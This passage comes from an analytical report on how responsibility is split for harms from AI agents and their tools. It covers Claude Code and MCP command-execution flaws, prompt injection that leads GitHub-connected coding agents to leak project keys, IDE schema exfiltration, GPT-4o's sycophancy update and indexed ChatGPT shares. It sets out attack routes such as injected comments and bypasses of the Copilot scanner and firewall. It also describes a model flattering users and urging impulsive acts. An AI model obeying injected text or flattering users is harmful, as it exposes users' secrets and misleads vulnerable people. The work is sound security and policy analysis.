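Immersive Labs agreed about the rule but thought it a poor fit for an agent, since opening an agent can run a program before the user has read any of the new code. It suggested recording a fingerprint of each settings file when the user grants trust, then asking for trust again if a file changes. Harmless changes would also trigger prompts, and some users would approve them without reading. But the maintainer would at least learn that a stranger had changed a file that could start programs.

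The scenario is difficult for the consent argument because the maintainer was opening the agent to check a stranger's code, so she had not neglected to check it before trusting it.

### Reports that Anthropic accepted

Anthropic has taken responsibility for fixing some very similar problems. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security firm Check Point describe three that they found.

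The best known is CVE-2025-59536, which involved the same connector and approval files as TrustFall. The stranger's program started before the user could answer the trust question, and in the researchers' test it opened on top of the unanswered dialog. The advisory, which Miggo's *CVE 2025 59536* reproduces, attributes this to a bug in the dialog. Anthropic received the report on 3 September 2025 and fixed the flaw by 22 September by making connectors wait for the user's approval.

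This flaw therefore differs from TrustFall in timing. The stranger's files, the program and the possible damage could be identical, but in TrustFall the user had already pressed Enter. Anthropic's distinction makes sense if pressing Enter is a real decision, since software that acts before the user decides makes her choice pointless, but it matters much less if she didn't know what she was deciding.

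Donenfeld and Vanunu had reported another flaw in July 2025 that fits Anthropic's later position less well. It concerned hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. A project's settings could define these hooks. When the researchers opened a project and clicked "Yes, proceed", a command from the project ran at once.

Here the user had already consented, yet Anthropic accepted the report, published an advisory and wrote a clearer warning. This seems to be the warning that version 2.1 later removed. So in 2025 Anthropic apparently agreed that it should fix a poor explanation of consent, but in 2026 it declined a report that made the same complaint.

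Anthropic could answer that the 2025 wording was worse. Users were told that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which suggested that they would be asked again. The later question did not suggest this, but it left out the fact that mattered most to the user.

### When Anthropic's own software said yes

In *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026, TRA-2026-27), the security firm Tenable reported a case in which no user had set the dangerous option. The case involves a tool that Anthropic publishes for running Claude Code automatically on GitHub. A project might use the tool to review changes that outsiders propose.

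The tool loaded the outsider's version of the project, including any connector file in it, and switched on the setting that approves all of a project's connectors. When someone with the right privileges triggered a review, for example by posting a comment, the outsider's connector started and could read the passwords and keys available to the job.

Tenable reported this on 12 February 2026. The next day, an automated account at HackerOne classed it as a configuration issue rather than a vulnerability. Tenable objected, and within a day Anthropic reopened the report and rated its severity low. Anthropic raised the rating to medium on 22 February and had released a fix by 24 March.

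The first answer was wrong even by its own standard, because the configuration was Anthropic's. The person who posted the comment had not approved any connectors and had no screen for refusing them. The project's owner had chosen to install the tool, but Anthropic had decided that the tool should approve every connector it found.

Tenable confirmed in March that the fix seemed to work. But Utevsky wrote in May that Anthropic's GitHub tool still approved project connectors automatically, and demonstrated that secrets could be stolen from a test project. It is unclear whether that test used the fixed version.

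### What separates the accepted reports from the declined ones

Four facts about each case might affect who should be responsible: who installed the dangerous part, who set the option that let it run, what the user learned before she agreed, and whether she could have foreseen the result. The table covers the first three.

| Case | Who supplied the program that ran | Who allowed it to run | What the user saw beforehand | Anthropic's response |
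|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project hooks, 2025 | A stranger | The stranger's settings, after the user accepted the project | A warning that implied a later request | Wrote a clearer warning |
| CVE-2025-59536 | A stranger | The stranger's settings | A question she had no time to answer | Fixed |
| Claude Desktop Extensions | A stranger, through a tool the user installed | The user, according to Anthropic | Permissions for separate tools | Declined |
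| TRA-2026-27 | A stranger | Anthropic's GitHub tool | Nothing | Closed, reopened and fixed |
| TrustFall | A stranger | The stranger's settings, after the user trusted the folder | A general question about trust | Declined |
| A stranger's change to a trusted project | A stranger | The user's earlier trust in her own work | Nothing new | Declined |

Whether the victim had installed the tool that ran the attacker's program doesn't explain the decisions. Only the Claude Desktop victim had installed it, and Anthropic declined two other reports in which the attacker supplied the connector too.

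Who gave the permission explains Tenable's case, but the same test would count against Anthropic in TrustFall, where the stranger had written the approval and the user had only accepted the folder containing it. Anthropic's decisions mostly depend more simply on whether the user had agreed to something before the code ran, though the hooks report is the exception.

This rule is easy to apply because a reviewer can check the order of events much more easily than what a user understood. But the rule also lets Anthropic move a risk outside its threat model by asking the user a broader question. The more a single "yes" covers, the fewer reports qualify, even if the user has learned less about what she accepted.

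Foreseeability, which also matters in product liability law, seems to have played little part in these decisions. A developer who installs Desktop Commander should expect that Claude might run the wrong program. She can less reasonably be expected to foresee that a calendar invitation could determine which program runs. Her settings alone do not determine this, because Claude selects which tools to combine after it reads her request. LayerX noted that small differences in wording can change what Claude does, so she could use the same setup safely for months.

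Claude Code's default has also changed since these disputes began. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, it now starts terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode unless the user or her organisation changes the setting. Anthropic would struggle to argue that a user who left the default alone had personally approved whatever the mode's classifier let through.

### The case for leaving these risks with users

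People who install software on their own computers normally accept some responsibility for it. Operating system makers don't promise to prevent every harmful combination of programs customers might install. Anthropic made this comparison when it advised users to be as cautious with connectors as with other third-party software.

Geordie AI gives the fullest defence of Anthropic's position. A newly installed copy of Claude Desktop cannot run code. The user becomes vulnerable only after she connects her calendar, installs a separate tool, grants permissions to both and then asks Claude to act on what it finds. Each step is a deliberate choice, and many developers take these steps because they want an agent that can do real work on their machines.

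A fix could also remove much of what those developers wanted. Geordie AI argues that preventing Claude from combining tools autonomously would eliminate the product's main benefit, and that strictly separating tools would break legitimate tasks. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that combining actions is the purpose of such agents. He thought that Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries, but that businesses should control which extensions their staff install.

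If Anthropic were responsible for every combination, its safest course would be to allow only connectors it had tested together. Users would lose access to specialised tools from small developers, and Anthropic would gain more control over what people may do with their own computers.

Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, said the industry has no common standard for describing what an agent may do with each tool, so any company that acted alone would be improvising.

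### The case against

The comparison with ordinary software leaves out Claude's part in the attack. An ordinary calendar does not send commands to another program just because someone has installed both. The danger arose when Claude passed text from one tool to the other. The user chose the two tools, but Anthropic wrote the software that allowed Claude to connect them.

Anthropic also helped distribute the tools. LayerX compared the extensions to browser add-ons because they install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace, but unlike browser add-ons, they did not run in a sandbox. By November 2026, Anthropic stated in its documentation that it reviews connectors against its listing criteria but does not audit their security. A user who had not read this could easily assume that someone had audited the security of a listed connector.

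Udo Schneider of the security firm Trend Micro told The Decoder that there is little wrong with taking such risks consciously and in a controlled way, but that many people adopt these tools without much thought because of the hype around them. Only the vendor can write the consent screen, so if consent transfers responsibility to the user, the vendor has a duty to make the risk clear.

Anthropic could also restrict some combinations of tools without banning them all. LayerX argued that Claude should get the user's explicit consent at least once before it passes calendar text to a tool that runs programs. Even Geordie AI, which defended Anthropic, recommended that agents never run code without a human decision, and said users need better information about which combinations are dangerous. Requiring consent would leave the calendar connector and Desktop Commander available and would not change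 most uses of either.

Another prompt would give limited protection, since few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command. Isolation would protect users who click without reading. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then released Desktop Extensions without one. Paz estimated that a proper repair would take weeks and require a full redesign, but the amount of work involved doesn't show that the risk belongs to the user.

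Anthropic's later changes to Claude Code suggest that it can narrow users' responsibility without abandoning an open platform. Anthropic's release notes for 2026 record several such steps:

- In June, it stopped two commands that list connectors from starting ones that an untrusted project had approved for itself.
- Also in June, it made the auto-accept-edits mode, whose dangers its bounty rules leave to the user, ask before changing certain files that can run code.
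- In July, its trust questions began to name the folder that the user's answer would cover.
- In July and August, it stopped project files from configuring auto mode, setting plugin options or turning on remote control of a session.

Utevsky had asked for the last kind of restriction on the settings that approve connectors, and Anthropic appears to have adopted only part of it. Its November documentation says that a downloaded project cannot approve its own connectors in a folder the user hasn't trusted. The wording implies that the project's approvals still take effect once she trusts the folder, which is when the TrustFall attack took place. The documentation also describes a separate approval prompt for a project's connectors, though some sessions skip it.

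Paz proposed a "shared responsibility" model, in which vendors and customers agree in advance who protects each layer of an AI tool. That would be better than deciding who is responsible after every report, but it would not by itself settle the Claude Desktop case. The calendar connector and Desktop Commander could each have a responsible owner while nobody had agreed to control what passed between them. Claude Desktop handles both sides of that exchange, so Anthropic is better placed to control it than the user or the developer of either tool.

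## Risks split between a shared protocol, a host program and the AI product

Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Desktop, but many other AI products combine parts from several organisations, none of which controls the whole product.

### The layers of an AI coding tool

A code editor with an agent in it usually has four layers. The lowest is a shared protocol such as MCP, whose maintainers also publish reference code so that other programmers don't have to write their own. MCP's reference code comes as software development kits (SDKs) for the main programming languages. The second layer is the host program, here the editor, which runs the connectors and the agent. The third is the added agent, which can read and change files, and the fourth is the resulting product, which a company ships under its own name.

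At each layer, people can assume that someone else performs the safety check. The protocol's maintainers expect the host to decide which programs may start. The editor's makers may have assumed, years before agents existed, that a person typed everything in a settings file. The agent's developers may consider file edits harmless because an edit doesn't run anything. The company that ships the product may trust the widely used components inside it.

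### How MCP starts a local program

MCP can connect a model to a tool on a remote server or on the user's own computer. For a local tool, the host normally starts the connector as a separate program and exchanges text with it through the operating system's standard input and output channels, a method called STDIO. A settings entry specifies which program to start and with what options.

OX Security's April 2026 investigation of this method, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, explains that MCP's SDKs run whatever command the entry contains. If the command starts a connector, the SDK returns a connection to it. Otherwise, the SDK returns an error, but only after the program has run. Cantina's *MCP stdio code execution risk* reproduces the TypeScript code that passes the command straight to the function that starts it.

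The SDK starts a program by running a command, which is safe while the product's developer writes that command. If the product has a settings page that lets an outsider write it, the page and the SDK together allow remote code execution. OX's researchers found four versions of this problem.

| How an outsider set the command | Example | What the product relied on | Why that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
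| On a settings page | LangFlow | People running it on their own computers | More than 915 copies were open to the internet |
| Through a permitted program | Flowise | A list of permitted programs | One of them could start other programs |
| Through the agent | Windsurf | The agent changing settings only for its user | The agent followed instructions from a website |
| Through an option the page did not show | Letta | A page that offered only remote connections | The server still accepted local ones |

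LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, is an example of split responsibility. It passes the user's settings to the MCP SDK, which starts the program. LangFlow's developers designed it for local use, where the person changing the settings owns the computer. Other people put it on public servers, where any visitor could get a session token without logging in. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026, and LangFlow's maintainers did not directly acknowledge it until 18 March.

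Some products use MCP through another layer. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, publishes an MCP adapter that passes the command on unchanged. A developer who uses the adapter may never look at the MCP code beneath it.

The download and server figures in the title of OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* are weak evidence of how many people were at risk. A download counts even if no outsider can reach the settings of the product that contains it. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, also judged the technical finding narrower than OX's headline suggested. OX's tests, in which the researchers ran commands on six live platforms, are better evidence.

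### CVEs for the products and none for the protocol

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 CVEs from the investigation, each for a different product built on MCP. OX's main post covers ten of them, marking three as patched, one as having a new warning and six only as reported. MCP itself received no CVE, and OX reported no change to the protocol.

Each patch therefore protects one product's users but doesn't prevent the next developer from making the same mistake. Other researchers had already reported at least five similar flaws in individual products during 2025 and 2026. No single vendor could fix the risky pairs of skills that Wang and colleagues found, but here OX could identify one place where a change might help every product.

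OX also names 13 projects whose maintainers rejected its reports, including MCP, LangChain's adapter, and tools from Amazon and NVIDIA. Some replied that their product is supposed to let users run code. Others said they provide only a transport layer, and that developers who build on it must secure their own products. A third group said the code runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but notes that an outsider could still use the computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

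Among the code editors and coding agents, only Windsurf received a CVE from this work. In Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, the user must approve at least one step before the agent changes the connector settings, but may not see what the change contains. The vendors do not count this as a vulnerability, for the same reason that Anthropic declined TrustFall. In OX's demonstration of the Windsurf attack, which it calls "zero-click", the user first copies a prompt from a hostile website but never approves the new connector.

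### What Anthropic said

Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was "expected", as Tom's Hardware also reports in *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. In *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, VentureBeat found no public statement from the company.

The fuller version of Anthropic's position comes from OX, which says Anthropic considers the way STDIO starts programs a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking input. That may be accurate, but the wording is OX's, and OX was arguing against that position. OX also says Anthropic did not object to publication, which does not mean Anthropic agreed with the findings.

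According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, the SDK does not try to protect the host from a hostile local connector because the connector "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Since STDIO "is not a sandbox", anyone who wants to run a connector with fewer privileges must isolate it themselves.

This reasoning is sound for a connector that the user meant to start. It fits OX's cases less well, because a stranger chose the program. The policy treats injection flaws in the official SDKs as vulnerabilities. The disagreement is over whether a stranger putting a command in a field meant for commands counts as injection.

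### Checks by every developer or one fix at the source

The best argument for leaving the check to developers is that only they know who filled in the settings. The SDK receives the same text whether a command comes from the computer's owner or a stranger. It also can't keep a complete list of good programs, since anyone can write a new connector. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports a similar argument from the security firm ARMO, which considers STDIO no more dangerous than downloading a software package. On this view, developers should treat connectors with the same care as packages, which they already know can contain hostile code.

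OX argues for a change at the source because of how developers behave in practice. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers say in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, and they argue that tens of thousands of developers will not each notice the same hazard. The SDK also doesn't warn developers that a function for connecting to a tool will run any program a stranger names, which they might not expect. Patch Day Alert calls ARMO's argument "technically substantive and practically irrelevant" because the mistake keeps recurring.

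flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX proposed:

- start only commands that a developer has declared in advance
- block high-risk programs by default
- make developers turn on a "dangerous mode" before the SDK accepts commands assembled from outside input
- require marketplaces to verify who wrote each connector.

OX's own tests count against the second proposal. Flowise already limited which programs could start, but the researchers bypassed the limit using a permitted program. A similar list in the SDK would also need to restrict each program's options. Dangerous mode would block nothing once a developer turned it on, but she would at least know the choice existed. Declaring commands in advance would give the most protection, because a visitor could choose from the list without adding to it. However, it would make it harder for users to add their own connectors,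 and an agent that can edit the list could still add commands to it.

OX's claim that one change to the SDKs would protect every product "instantly" is too optimistic, because developers would first have to install the new version. Some would delay if it broke their customers' connectors.

Still, the two approaches are compatible. The SDK could make fixed commands the default, while each product decides who may change them. The recurring CVEs are a good reason to set that default, since they show that many developers skip the check MCP leaves to them. Whether a court would hold a protocol's authors liable for those skipped checks is a separate question.

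The MCP project has already set some rules for hosts. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring any host with one-click installation to show the exact command, warn the user and wait for her approval. The project adopted the proposal, which leaves the protocol unchanged. This approval step helps a user whose editor is about to start a stranger's program. It would not have helped LangFlow's operators, because there the stranger was using the interface and would have approved the command.

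### MCP's move to the Linux Foundation

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, four months before OX published. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation as a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation.

The move had little effect on who could change the code. The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers keep control of its technical direction. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) says that "little changes" for MCP and that the Linux Foundation will not dictate its technical direction. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* also describes the governance model as unchanged, and the company promised to keep investing in the protocol.

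Anthropic could therefore have told OX that the decision belonged to the maintainers. It did not make that argument in its one-word answer, and OX kept addressing its requests to Anthropic. Appealing to the foundation is unlikely to help because it has promised to stay out of technical decisions. That leaves the maintainers, who can change the SDKs but do not run the products in which strangers reached the settings.

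The maintainers have a procedure for flaws that several SDKs share. The maintainers who receive a report check whether it affects the other official SDKs, then coordinate the fixes and advisories. This procedure would suit OX's finding, but the maintainers would first have to agree that the behaviour is a flaw.

By November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project also had a Security Interest Group to receive such concerns. Its scope includes how to isolate local connectors and how a host can verify the programs it starts. The group passes the work on to the teams responsible, and leaves the makers of particular host programs to write guides to securing them.

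### IDEsaster and the features that editors already had

MCP, a new protocol, gave old kinds of product a dangerous ability. Risks also arise when someone adds an agent to an old program whose features were safe while only people used them. In December 2025, Ari Marzouk, a security researcher at Microsoft, described many such cases under the name IDEsaster. An IDE (integrated development environment) is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing programs. Resilient Cyber's *Exploiting AI IDEs*, an interview with Marzouk, reports more than 30 vulnerabilities and 24 CVEs.

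One of Marzouk's examples uses a feature that helps programmers avoid typing errors. Many settings and data files are in a format called JSON. Such a file can give the web address of a schema, a description of what the file should contain, and the editor downloads the schema to check the file. Data can then leave the computer in four steps:

1. The agent reads a stranger's instructions, for example on a web page.
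2. It opens a private file in the user's project.
3. It writes a new JSON file whose schema address leads to the stranger's server and includes the private data.
4. The editor requests that address so that it can check the new file, and the stranger's server receives the data.

The agent only read one file and wrote another. The editor sent the data out, as it would for any JSON file with a schema. A person could write the same address by hand but would have no reason to put her own secrets in it. A product team might remove the agent's web tools and believe it had eliminated outside communication, the third part of Willison's trifecta, forgetting that the editor has its own connection.

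In response, Cursor turned off automatic schema downloads by default, according to the public record for CVE-2025-49150. Users got this protection by updating. Two other coding agents, JetBrains's Junie and Roo Code, also received CVEs for this route. Anthropic instead added a security warning to Claude Code's documentation, which users had to find and act on.

Part of the difference comes from what each company ships. Cursor is a complete editor built from VS Code's code, so its makers could change a default they had inherited. Claude Code often works alongside another company's editor, whose settings Anthropic does not control. Anthropic could still control which files its agent writes without asking, as it later did for some files in auto-accept-edits mode. The Antigravity flaw that ndevtk described also arose when an agent's edit triggered an editor feature.

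Marzouk proposes a remedy he calls "Secure for AI", under which makers of existing software would review its features again on the assumption that an agent may use them, possibly on a stranger's instructions. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ReversingLabs that the underlying editor has become part of what an attacker can use.

The principle is sensible, but it doesn't say who should do the review. The editor's makers know every feature that reacts to a changed file, while the agent's makers know which files it can change. Microsoft can examine both sides because it makes VS Code and owns GitHub, which makes Copilot. An independent developer who writes an agent add-on can't change the editor. When the layers belong to different companies, the one that ships them together is best placed to test the combination. If the user installs the agent herself, no company has shipped that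 combination. In that case, a safer default in the editor would protect more people than separate warnings from each agent's maker.

### Agents attached to GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions runs programs automatically when something happens in a software project, such as someone proposing a change. Projects give it passwords and keys for those programs to use. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) showed how a stranger could steal these passwords and keys through agents from three vendors. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped test the method, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

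The stranger puts instructions in the title of a proposed change, in a problem report or in a comment. The agent reads this text as part of its job, runs commands that reveal the project's keys, and publishes the result on GitHub, where the stranger can read it. The stranger needs no server because the instructions and the keys both pass through GitHub. By default, GitHub withholds keys when a proposed change comes from an outsider's copy of the project, so an attack through such a change works only if the project's owners have relaxed that rule.

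Copilot was the hardest of the three to attack because GitHub had added three protections around the model. Each covered only part of the system:

- GitHub removed sensitive values from the environment in which Copilot ran commands, but other programs on the same machine, including an MCP server, still held them, and Copilot could read them there.
- A scanner checked Copilot's work for keys but recognised them only in their usual form.
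- A firewall blocked most outside addresses but had to allow GitHub, where Copilot delivers its work.

Copilot's user also had to assign the stranger's problem report to the agent. The instructions were in a part of the report that GitHub does not display, so she could not have found them by reading the page.

All three vendors paid bounties for these findings, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported in April 2026 that none had assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

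| Agent | Bounty | What the vendor did | CVE or advisory for the finding |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and expanded its documentation | None |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report | None |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500 | Closed the report, then reopened it and said it was exploring further restrictions | None |

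Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 but said that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That limit is reasonable for a team that reviews only its colleagues' work, but serious for an open project, which receives changes from strangers and might want a security tool for that reason. Guan also objected that an agent could read the same keys without the blocked command, and recommended that projects permit only the tools an agent needs.

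GitHub first called the Copilot problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then used the product's code to show that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report, described the cause as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and paid in March 2026.

Users of older versions had little chance of learning any of this. Many projects fix the version of each tool so that updates can't break their work, and rely on scanners to check those versions against published CVEs and advisories. No CVE or advisory had been published, so the scanners had nothing to report. Between November 2025, when Anthropic paid its bounty, and April 2026, when Guan published, users with an old copy of Anthropic's tool could have discovered the danger only by rereading the documentation or studying changes to the code. Tenable's report on another of Anthropic's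 GitHub tools (TRA-2026-27) at least led to a public notice from Tenable.

On 24 April, nine days after Guan's post, Google published an advisory for a related flaw in Gemini CLI and its GitHub tool. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 10.0 and describes changes to how the software trusts folders and permits tools. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits two other researchers, Elad Meged and Devansh Batham. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the attack used a hostile settings file and affected Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 and the GitHub tool before 0.1.22. Maintainers of a project with an older version would therefore have learned that they needed to update, but not that a stranger's comment could expose the project's keys. It is unclear whether the update also stops Guan's attack.

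The Next Web suggests that vendors lack an established way to disclose such flaws because prompt injection comes from the model's behaviour and has only partial fixes. That partly explains the lack of disclosure, but Microsoft had already assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, which also began with text from an outsider. A vendor can list the affected versions before deciding whether the model or the software around it was at fault.

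A version number would be less useful for Copilot Agent, because GitHub runs it on its own servers and can change it for everyone at once. An advisory would still have given project owners a reason to look for signs of theft and replace their keys.

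## Harms from combined features when there is no attacker

Guan's report on the GitHub agents described a theft, which security teams know how to assess. Combined features can also harm people when there is no attacker, such as when someone tells a chatbot about her marriage or sends a friend a link.

No existing process obviously covers harms of this kind. Microsoft's standard bounties, for instance, cover only flaws that help an attacker. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the safety tests it used to block launches were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of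 distress. Their New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. The senders were not complaining, which is part of the difficulty, because people whom a product is misleading may also be very satisfied with it.

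### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

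OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, described a combination of changes. Willison (2025), who had called the first "relatively thin", compared the second to the report engineers write after an outage.

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers often test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it for launch.

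The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data with others that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually". The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A simple model shows how changes that look harmless alone could produce flattery together. Suppose that the total score of an answer is a weighted sum of n reward signals:

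S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is one signal's score and each w is its weight. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one. Engineers then add two new signals, each of which scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. With either new signal alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.4 points, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training pushes the model towards flattery.

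The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches OpenAI's explanation that the changes together weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have" played a part. Its launch process also had no test for sycophancy, so a change that looked beneficial alone could still have increased sycophancy by itself.

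Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, closer to OpenAI's first account. Teams that examined the update found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. If so, one change may have been enough to cause the sycophancy. OpenAI could settle this by training versions that each include only one of the changes and measuring how sycophantic they are, but neither of its accounts includes such a comparison.

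User memory may have added to the effect after training. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. It didn't explain how. One plausible explanation is that a model inclined to agree remembers a user's theory from last week and endorses it again in a conversation about something else. A tester who starts each chat with an empty memory would never see this.

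### What the testers noticed and who decided

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare different versions on small groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. With most faults, unhappy users would have alerted OpenAI to the problem, but in this case the flattery itself may have improved the A/B results.

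Before OpenAI launches a model, experienced staff talk to it in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some said that this model felt slightly off. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees said that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, so it is unclear whether the decision-makers had a vague warning or a specific one.

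Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Neither OpenAI nor the Times names the person who approved it. OpenAI said it had launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The restored version, from March, also flattered users, but less. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose improvements in maths, science and coding. In August, it released GPT-5, a less validating default model.

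The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI faces lawsuits over some deaths. These cases are a reason to take sycophancy seriously, but they do not measure the damage done by an update that was fully in place for only a few days.

OpenAI promised to change its launch process by adding tests for sycophancy, inviting some volunteers to try new models early, and announcing even small updates along with their known limitations. It would also let behaviour problems, including problems with personality, block a launch even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. This last change matters most for ownership, because the Model Behavior team had seen a problem and could not stop the release. OpenAI did not say who would decide when testers and user data disagreed.

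The sycophancy tests were overdue. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. That would leave users to fix part of the problem through their settings. It may help people who find flattery annoying, but someone who believes the flattery has little reason to change the setting.

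### Private chats in search results

ChatGPT's shared links caused a more familiar kind of harm by exposing private information. A user could turn a conversation into a web page and send the address to a friend. Strangers couldn't guess the address, so the page stayed fairly private unless someone passed the address on.

OpenAI then added a checkbox to the sharing window that let search engines list the page. It was labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with "Allows it to be shown in web searches" underneath. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* dates the change from archived copies of OpenAI's help page. On 26 April 2025, OpenAI still told users that search engines did not index shared links. Two days later, it told them they could turn indexing on.

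Three features combined to produce the leak. The share button turned a private conversation into a public page, the checkbox opened that page to search engines, and Google's search helped strangers find it. A shared page was not supposed to appear in searches unless the user ticked the checkbox, which had no effect on conversations that weren't shared.

In July, Fast Company found almost 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, some about mental health and relationships. According to Fortune (2025), the conversations did not directly identify the users, but several contained details that could help someone do so. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher later collected a much larger set. It included what appeared to be confidential contracts, along with many harmless requests for LinkedIn posts.

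OpenAI and Google both declined to comment to Fast Company. On 31 July, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company had removed the checkbox. He called it a "short-lived experiment" to help people find useful conversations, and pointed out that users had to choose a chat and then tick the box. He conceded that the feature gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. OpenAI began asking search engines to remove the pages they had listed.

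OpenAI changed the product even though it had a record of two deliberate actions and had explicitly mentioned web searches on its screen. Anthropic had similar evidence of consent in the TrustFall dispute and used it to decline the report.

Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, explains why ticking the box was weak evidence of what users wanted. To understand the option, they had to know that a page can be public but hard to find, that search engines keep an index, and that ChatGPT could control whether a page was in it. Many users also click through any window that interrupts what they are trying to do. Others may have assumed that the box couldn't mean Google, since hardly anyone would want that.

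Clearer wording would have helped only some users. Meta's AI app had a "Post to feed" button and explained that anyone could see the posted conversation. Willison thought this explanation was excellent, though he noted that Meta might have recently improved it. Users had still published humiliating conversations, apparently without realising it.

In *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, Google told Ars Technica that publishers "have full control over whether they are indexed by search engines". This is a fair reason for Google to leave the fix to OpenAI, which could remove the option without Google's help. But OpenAI could not recall every copy. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes shared conversations that anyone could read on the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages.

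No regulator appears to have taken public action over the episode. Other companies then had the same problem. Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025 that conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, could be found on Google. According to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026), users found shared Claude conversations there too in July 2026, and some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

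Anthropic said it did not give search engines lists of shared chats, and that people made a conversation public when they shared it. *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Axios search engines could find a link only after someone had posted it somewhere they could access, such as a forum. This explanation makes users responsible, but the person who posts a link may be a friend the user sent it to. By the time Nolan wrote, the search that had revealed the conversations no longer worked, though many of the pages were still online.

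### Sexualised images on X

The Grok episode involved deliberate abuse, but the abusers did not have to break into anything. They used features that Musk's companies offered to the public:

- People could post ordinary photos on Musk's social network, X.
- Grok could edit a photo when a user described the change in words.
- Grok could post the result as a public reply, where others could see it and pass it on.

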